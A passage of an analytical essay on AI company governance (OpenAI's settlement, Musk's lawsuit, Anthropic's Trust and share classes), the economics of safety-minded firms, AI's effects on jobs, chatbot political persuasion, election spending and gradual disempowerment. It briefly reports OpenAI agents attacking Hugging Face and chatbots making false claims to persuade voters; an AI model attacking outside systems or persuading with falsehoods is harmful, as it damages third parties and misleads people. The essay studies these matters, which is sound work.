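Some of the protections have gaps. The nonprofit's board can choose to give up the special shares that carry its control. California gets 21 days' notice of major changes but can't veto them, although it could sue if OpenAI broke the agreement. The conditions require the company to publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles, but changes to the Charter aren't among those that require notice. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. Oversight of that decision therefore depended on how closely the two states were monitoring the company.

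The public also lost a provision of the 2019 arrangement. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI built AGI, and the nonprofit would then have governed AGI for everyone's benefit. Microsoft's rights now last until 2032 and include AGI. Whitmer considers the settlement much better than the December plan but a bad deal "compared to what OpenAI should have been".

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 crisis partly supports him, since the board tried to assert itself and failed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but management announced and defended that decision as its own, so it doesn't refute him.

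### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who owns the competing developer xAI, sued OpenAI over its change of structure and sought $134 billion. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

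On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because he had filed them too late, according to Fortune (2026). The jury did not rule on the accusations themselves, and Musk said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reports.

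The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, but it suggests that donors are unreliable enforcers of a mission. A donor has to notice a gradual change soon enough to sue and be able to afford a long trial, and this donor also stood to gain if a competitor lost. The two attorneys general achieved more by negotiating before the change took effect.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

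Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects.

This status allows a board to put the public first but rarely compels it to. Anthropic says it gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh externalities when they decide whether to deploy a system. Directors who chose the profitable option could usually say that they had weighed all the interests involved and judged that option best. People outside the company would also have trouble challenging them, because mainly shareholders can sue over how directors balance those interests.

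Even well-meaning directors may not know how to act on a public purpose such as benefiting humanity, because it could justify opposite decisions. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) calculates how a socially minded AI firm should set its prices. If the firm cares about total welfare, it should charge less than the most profitable price so that more people can use its AI. If it cares most about keeping jobs stable, it should charge more than that price for a while.

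Anthropic thought its legal status wasn't enough, so it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees act through one of five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale when Anthropic went public, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, sets out what each class can do.

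| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters |

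Public investors can't outvote the founders, and even together they can't replace the Trust's directors. This protects the company well against shareholders who want quick profits.

The Trust offers much less protection against the founders' own mistakes. Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. Fried approved of that rule because trustees who feared removal would not go too far. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the terms filed in October 2026 let the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. They could do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

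The employees' vote would be an effective check if they cared more about the mission than about their shares. Some probably do, since employees of the leading companies wrote the open letter that called for pacing. But Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company until enough founders leave, and the Trust to take control only after that. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

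### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its filing that it must balance their interests against other people's, and directs them to a list of risks arising from its governance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If it did, the effect was too small to spoil the sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Investors may have accepted the mission or expected it to cost them very little.

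The filing gave them grounds for expecting that. Mowshowitz finds that it plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. It presents pacing as something the whole industry must do together, and it warns that the business will fall behind its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else. So the company was willing to do more alone than investors could have learned from the filing, at least when the delay was short.

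Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers risks to the public and wants companies to publish a second prospectus on those risks. The filing's focus is unsurprising, because securities law exists to protect people who buy shares. But his proposal would fill a gap, because members of the public, such as patients whose hospital gets hacked, can't opt out of the risks the way investors can by not buying shares.

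Suppliers and lenders can also put pressure on a company without votes. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments and bought about $1 billion of its stock. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic expects to grow fast enough to pay, but a long pause could threaten that growth. Even if the trustees appoint directors who care about safety, those directors will still have to make sure the company can pay its bills.

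### Why selling a safe product may not help

Gans's model asks whether a company with the right mission could prevent harm even if nobody interfered with it. He published it in the journal *Management Science* as *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*

His assumptions favour such a company. He assumes that AGI is dangerous, that a safe version is possible and cheap to make, and that some funders are willing to give up profit to support it. The company they fund tries to minimise the use of harmful, "unrestricted" AGI, but must cover its costs. Other firms can also build AGI, at considerable expense, and care only about profit.

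Suppose, for example, that there are 100 users and that serving them costs nothing once the AGI exists. Forty would pay 10 for an unrestricted version but only 6 for a safe one. The other 60 would pay 6 for either.

A for-profit firm with no competitors earns the most, 760, by selling the unrestricted version at 10 and the safe version at 6. Selling only the unrestricted version would earn it at most 600. So even a firm with no interest in safety sells the safe version to 60 people.

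The safety-minded firm sells only the safe version, so it could earn at most 600 without competitors. It can't spend more than that on getting to AGI first, while the for-profit firm could spend up to 760. The for-profit firm is therefore likely to win the race.

If the safety-minded firm wins anyway, the outcome depends on whether its rival follows. The rival would drop its own safe version, because two identical products would start a price war, and sell only the unrestricted one. The safety-minded firm then has these options:

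| Safety-minded firm's price | Rival's best price | Users of the unrestricted version | Safety-minded firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the market | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | Just under 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Just under 6 | 40 | 120 |
| Pays each user just over 4 | No price attracts anyone | 0 | A loss of more than 400 |

If the safety-minded firm charges 5, it makes matters worse, because its rival cuts the price of the unrestricted version to keep customers and everyone ends up using it. If it charges 2, the same 40 people use the unrestricted version as would if the safety-minded firm did not exist. The firm can reduce that number only by paying people to use its product.

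The safety-minded firm succeeds if its presence keeps the rival out. For example, if developing AGI costs 300 and the rival expects to earn 240, the rival will stay away. Gans thinks the rival is more likely to find entry worthwhile. If development costs 150, the rival enters, and the safety-minded firm's revenue of 120 doesn't cover its costs, so it would do better not to push hard to win the race.

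The earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concluded that a safety-minded firm had neither the incentive nor the ability to limit unrestricted AGI by competing. The published version is slightly less absolute, saying that the firm could do so at a "prohibitive financial cost". A rich enough donor or a government might pay that cost, and Gans suggests a global project run by governments. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help under some conditions.

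The model assumes that some people will pay more for the dangerous version. Grok's image editor shows that such customers exist. But businesses usually prefer agents that stay within their instructions, so making those products safer also makes them more profitable. Gans's conclusion is more convincing for harms to outsiders, because customers have no reason to pay to avoid those harms.

### The race to the top

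In Gans's model, a safety-minded firm affects its rivals only through prices. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it can change how rivals behave. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He could therefore accept Gans's result and still defend his company.

Amodei describes how the process works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The process works best for the leading company, but he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

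The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. But governments were also asking for them, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

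Companies have also loosened these policies under competitive pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Stan, Anthropic weakened its pledge in early 2026, within months of calling for the whole industry to slow down. Neither its public benefit status nor the Trust prevented the change. A company could defend such a change by arguing that a pause helps nobody if its rivals keep going, but every company in the race could use the same argument to excuse itself. A pledge that depends on rivals being careful adds little protection when they are reckless.

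The company structures themselves have hardly spread. Fried and Reiter point out that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted guardians when they left OpenAI and founded their own companies. If responsible governance attracted staff and customers as strongly as Amodei believes, founders who had seen OpenAI's crisis from the inside might have offered a better version of its governance. They may instead have concluded that guardians cause trouble.

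Amodei's evidence is his own recollections of hiring. A stronger test would be to track particular practices over several years, recording when each company adopted them and whether it kept them once they became burdensome. His theory is most plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and easy for outsiders to see, such as publishing test results. It is less plausible for limits on the use of internal models, because a job candidate or customer can't tell whether a company follows them.

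### A decision that management opposed

None of this shows whether guardians can make a company act against its own interests. To show that, they would have to force a lasting decision that cost the company a lot of money and that its managers openly opposed. The evidence would be most convincing if the decision protected people outside the company who aren't its customers, since managers already have reasons to protect customers.

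The delays of late 2026 are not an example of a board overruling management about a product, because management chose them. Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI comes closer, since the nonprofit board forced it on an unwilling company, but it lasted only days and concerned a person rather than a product.

OpenAI's settlement of October 2025 is the best example so far of a legal structure constraining an AI company. OpenAI wanted to free its business from its nonprofit, but state officials made it keep the nonprofit in control. They had that power only because OpenAI's founders had chosen to make it a charity ten years earlier. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over its mission.

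Guardians may also have influence that outsiders never see, because managers who expect the committee to block a model may fix it or drop it without a dispute. OpenAI could reveal this influence by publishing the committee's objections after a delay, along with the company's response to each. At Anthropic, the clearest test would come if directors appointed by the Trust refused to release a model that the founders wanted to sell. The founders would then have to decide whether to ask employees to help them overrule the Trust.

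## Effects on work, public opinion and political power

Even a board that always put the public first could decide only about its own company's models. When a graduate can't find a first job as a programmer, no single release is to blame, because several companies sell tools that write code and thousands of employers decide how many beginners to hire. Political opinions can also shift slightly with each chatbot conversation, whichever company made the chatbot. All developers contribute to these effects but don't have to include them in their accounts.

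### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, very few for a workforce the size of America's. But the count leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. In June, Goldman estimated from its modelling that the industries AI affects were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month.

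The count may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI, since chief executives who hired too many people might prefer to blame technology. The monthly figures give some reason to suspect this, because they fell much more in five months than AI's ability to replace workers could have. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

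Goldman also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend. Subtracting these jobs from the number lost would be a mistake, because they end when the buildings are finished and few laid-off marketing staff can become electricians.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey that asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, for example because their tasks were automated. About 3 percent said yes. Roughly 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

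Three percent of about 160 million American workers is nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But fewer than 40 people in the survey said yes, so a few careless answers would change the result a lot. People also don't always know why they lost a job. The true number is probably between the two, but that range is too wide to be much help.

Goldman expects employers to do little hiring or firing through 2027, and AI to displace more people in later years (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). The bank's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and he found that companies have usually waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If he is right, the number of layoffs outside a recession is a poor guide to how many employees companies could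 already do without.

### Young people who are never hired

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses them to compare young workers in exposed occupations, where AI can do many of the tasks, with young workers in less exposed ones. In the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. For example, if the number of young workers in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, the number in exposed occupations would have fallen from 100 to about 89.

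Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the revision finds no sign of economy-wide job losses. Companies are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so the change doesn't show up in layoff counts. The declines are concentrated where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help workers.

The gap remains when the researchers account for technology companies, interest rates and remote work. However, it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The three economists call their findings descriptive rather than causal, which seems right.

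Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the government's monthly household survey and didn't find it. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, in the months when graduates look for work. Unemployment in this group was not unusually high in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

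Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but counts as employed in the household survey. Fairlie and Wu's comparison years include 2023 to 2025, so their comparison would not show any damage that AI had already done by then.

French data show a pattern similar to ADP's. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are also ending, so people who already have jobs are keeping them while fewer newcomers are hired. Companies that use AI heavily employ about as many people in total as other companies.

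Goldman found that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

### When replacing people pays the firm but not society

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but barely more productive than the people it replaces. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they argue that this kind harms workers most. Very productive automation lowers prices and makes people richer, so they buy more of other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. So-so automation replaces workers but creates few jobs in this way.

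Suppose a worker costs a firm $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, because the next employer has no use for some of her experience. An AI system does the same work for $28 an hour, which is also what it costs to run. The firm saves $2 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $10, so society is $8 an hour worse off.

| Hourly cost of the AI | Firm's gain | Worker's loss | Change for society |
|---|---|---|---|
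| $28 | $2 | $10 | −$8 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $5 | $25 | $10 | +$15 |

The firm will replace the worker if the replacement costs less than $30, but society gains only if it costs less than $20. If she could earn $30 elsewhere, both limits would be $30 and the firm's choice would be right for everyone.

Taxes widen the gap. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera found in 2020 that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. A firm that replaces a person with software therefore saves money on tax.

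Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson want developers to focus on AI that makes workers more productive. Developers may find AI that replaces them more profitable. A tool that makes a $60,000 employee 15 percent more productive is worth at most about $9,000 a year to the employer, while one that does the whole job could sell for several times that.

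The best reply is that so-so technology may improve. If the AI in the example became much cheaper, the $8 loss would become a $15 gain, but the worker would still be $10 worse off unless someone compensated her.

AI that helps workers can also reduce hiring. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and by roughly 30 percent for the least experienced. A company with a fixed number of complaints to handle would need 23 percent fewer beginners if each resolved 30 percent more. But it would need more beginners if cheaper service attracted enough new customers.

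### Time saved and what users gain

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If that time produces useful discoveries, most of the benefit will go to people who never paid for the tools.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI. People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

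Faster work at one stage may also just lengthen the queue at the next. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

Whether such gains exceed the earnings lost to layoffs depends on which estimate of job losses is used. If each of the 208,000 laid-off workers in Goldman's figure lost $50,000 in earnings before finding equally good work, the total would be about $10 billion over three and a half years, far less than the $172 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and Collis's surveys imply for American chatbot users. With the YouGov figure of nearly 5 million people, the same loss per person comes to about $240 billion, more than the estimated surplus for 2024 and 2025 combined.

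Neither total includes graduates who never got hired, and part of what workers lose goes to employers as lower costs. The comparison can favor either side, depending on which job count one accepts, so I wouldn't put much weight on confident claims about the balance so far.

### Chatbots that change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. They compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

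The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points on average. In a follow-up one month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The experiments also measured which changes make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
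| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

AI persuaded people much better by presenting many facts than by using personal data to tailor its arguments. Tailoring, which many people had feared, barely helped. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

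The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 claims. This may be because a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of true ones. Someone in a nine-minute conversation has no time to check 25 claims, so false claims can persuade as well as true ones.

Restricting the largest models would do little about this. Choosing among possible replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a good laptop could run such a model. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size. A routine update could therefore make a model more persuasive without the developer intending it.

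A second set of experiments, which *Nature* published in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims.

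The shift was 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and most of those who moved probably still preferred Trump, so it doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides. The researchers paid people to take part, but a campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot, and its opponent would have a chatbot too.

A political slant in a popular general-purpose chatbot would not be offset in the way that rival campaigns might offset each other. If one company's model slightly favoured one party, it would push very many people in the same direction, and they may not expect persuasion from a product they use for other reasons. This could happen without anyone planning it, and the company's revenue would probably stay the same.

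### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also spent money to influence who would write the rules. In August 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The fund supports a single national approach to AI instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

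On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since stricter rules may cost a company less if it already follows similar ones. Meta set up its own funds for state elections.

Companies have much stronger reasons to spend money on influencing rules than any one person their products affect. Suppose looser rules would earn a company $1 billion but cost each of 300 million people $10, or $3 billion in all. The company could sensibly pay up to $100 million to raise the chance of getting those rules by 10 percentage points, while each person could sensibly pay no more than $1 to prevent that increase.

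The effect of such spending is hard to judge. A fund can build a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. It can also succeed without winning a race, if legislators drop their bills to avoid becoming its next target.

Voters had a clearer effect when they voted directly on data centres. Cameron reports that J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterms, and that 40 went against development. Many of these voters were worried about electricity and water rather than AI itself, but their votes still restricted data centres, which the whole industry needs.

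### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, who objected to Bostrom's calculation, fears that this kind of influence could fade. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI rebels and no single disaster occurs.

The argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because citizens vote and customers choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does those things better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves. Competition keeps the process going, because a company or country that insists on using people falls behind those that use AI.

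Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 of it from wages. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 40 and has to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and only 20 comes from wages, the same strike costs the government 10, and it has more reason to worry about upsetting the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to states that rely on oil revenue and often give little attention to their citizens.

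They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made news and entertainment can affect what voters ask for. People might no longer be able to reverse the process by the time they wanted to.

Carvalho makes a similar argument but worries more about the people who own the AI. He points out that industrial countries built their welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. An elite that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and sees competition policy as a critical defence.

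One objection is that people who don't work already have political power. Governments compete for pensioners' votes, for example, even though pensioners produce little. But pensioners won their rights while they were working, and their votes count only because officials, police and soldiers, whom AI might also replace, respect election results.

Another objection is that AI systems that served their users faithfully would warn them and help them organise. This could help a great deal, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a company's AI would serve the company just as faithfully, and the company could probably afford better AI than its former employees.

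Norway is a better counterexample, because it has enormous oil revenue and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights and their share of the wealth while governments still need them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how the process could happen but do not measure it, and there is little evidence yet that it has gone far. The payroll data show no widespread loss of jobs, and local voters can still block data centres. A steady fall in the share of government revenue that comes from people's work would be a useful early warning.

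### Whether institutions will set the pace

How soon these effects could arrive depends partly on how quickly organisations change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative. But they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit the speed of those effects more than the technology will.

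The essay rejects two common views. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make AI fit them, even where AI would be an improvement. The essay's example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers want to know how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it with computer simulations.

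If promising drugs are already queuing for trials, a year's delay to an AI system that would add more drugs to the queue may harm few patients. The growing backlog that many scientists reported suggests that such queues exist. If so, reforming trials could save more lives than releasing the next model sooner, and Bostrom's calculation exaggerates what people lose by delaying AI. This conclusion would change if AI could also shorten the trials.

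Harmful uses of AI often face fewer obstacles than beneficial ones. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without the approval, training and budget that a hospital needs before it changes how it works. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of finding one another. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI much more than some of its dangers. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

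Adoption figures give their view some support. According to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites, a quarter of American workplaces use AI four years after ChatGPT came out. But that is 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier, so organisations may be changing faster than their managers expect.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research on AI. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. This result is a useful check on forecasts based on tasks with easily verified answers. However, agents could still speed up AI development considerably by doing its well-defined parts, as METR's review of Anthropic suggests they already do.

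### How fast people want AI to advance

In surveys, many more Americans favour caution than speed, though the questions present different trade-offs. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, asked people to choose between keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

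The question mentions a trade-off, but "more slowly" could mean a delay of a month or a decade. People may also have been voting for data security, which is popular for reasons unrelated to pace.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. The 64 percent combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it met those conditions with people who never want it. It is also easy to agree that AI should be "proven safe", a standard few technologies would meet.

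The *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 percent favoured a pause has a similar problem. Its question combined AI development with data centre construction, so someone worried only about their electricity bill could have said yes.

These surveys are good evidence that most Americans don't want developers to put speed first. They don't show how long a delay people would accept, because none of the questions mentions what people might lose by waiting. A better survey would offer specific choices, such as powerful AI in five years with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe or in 15 years with a 1 percent chance, and describe the medical benefits people might miss during the extra ten years. Researchers could then compare the answers of the old, the sick and the young, who have the most reason to disagree.
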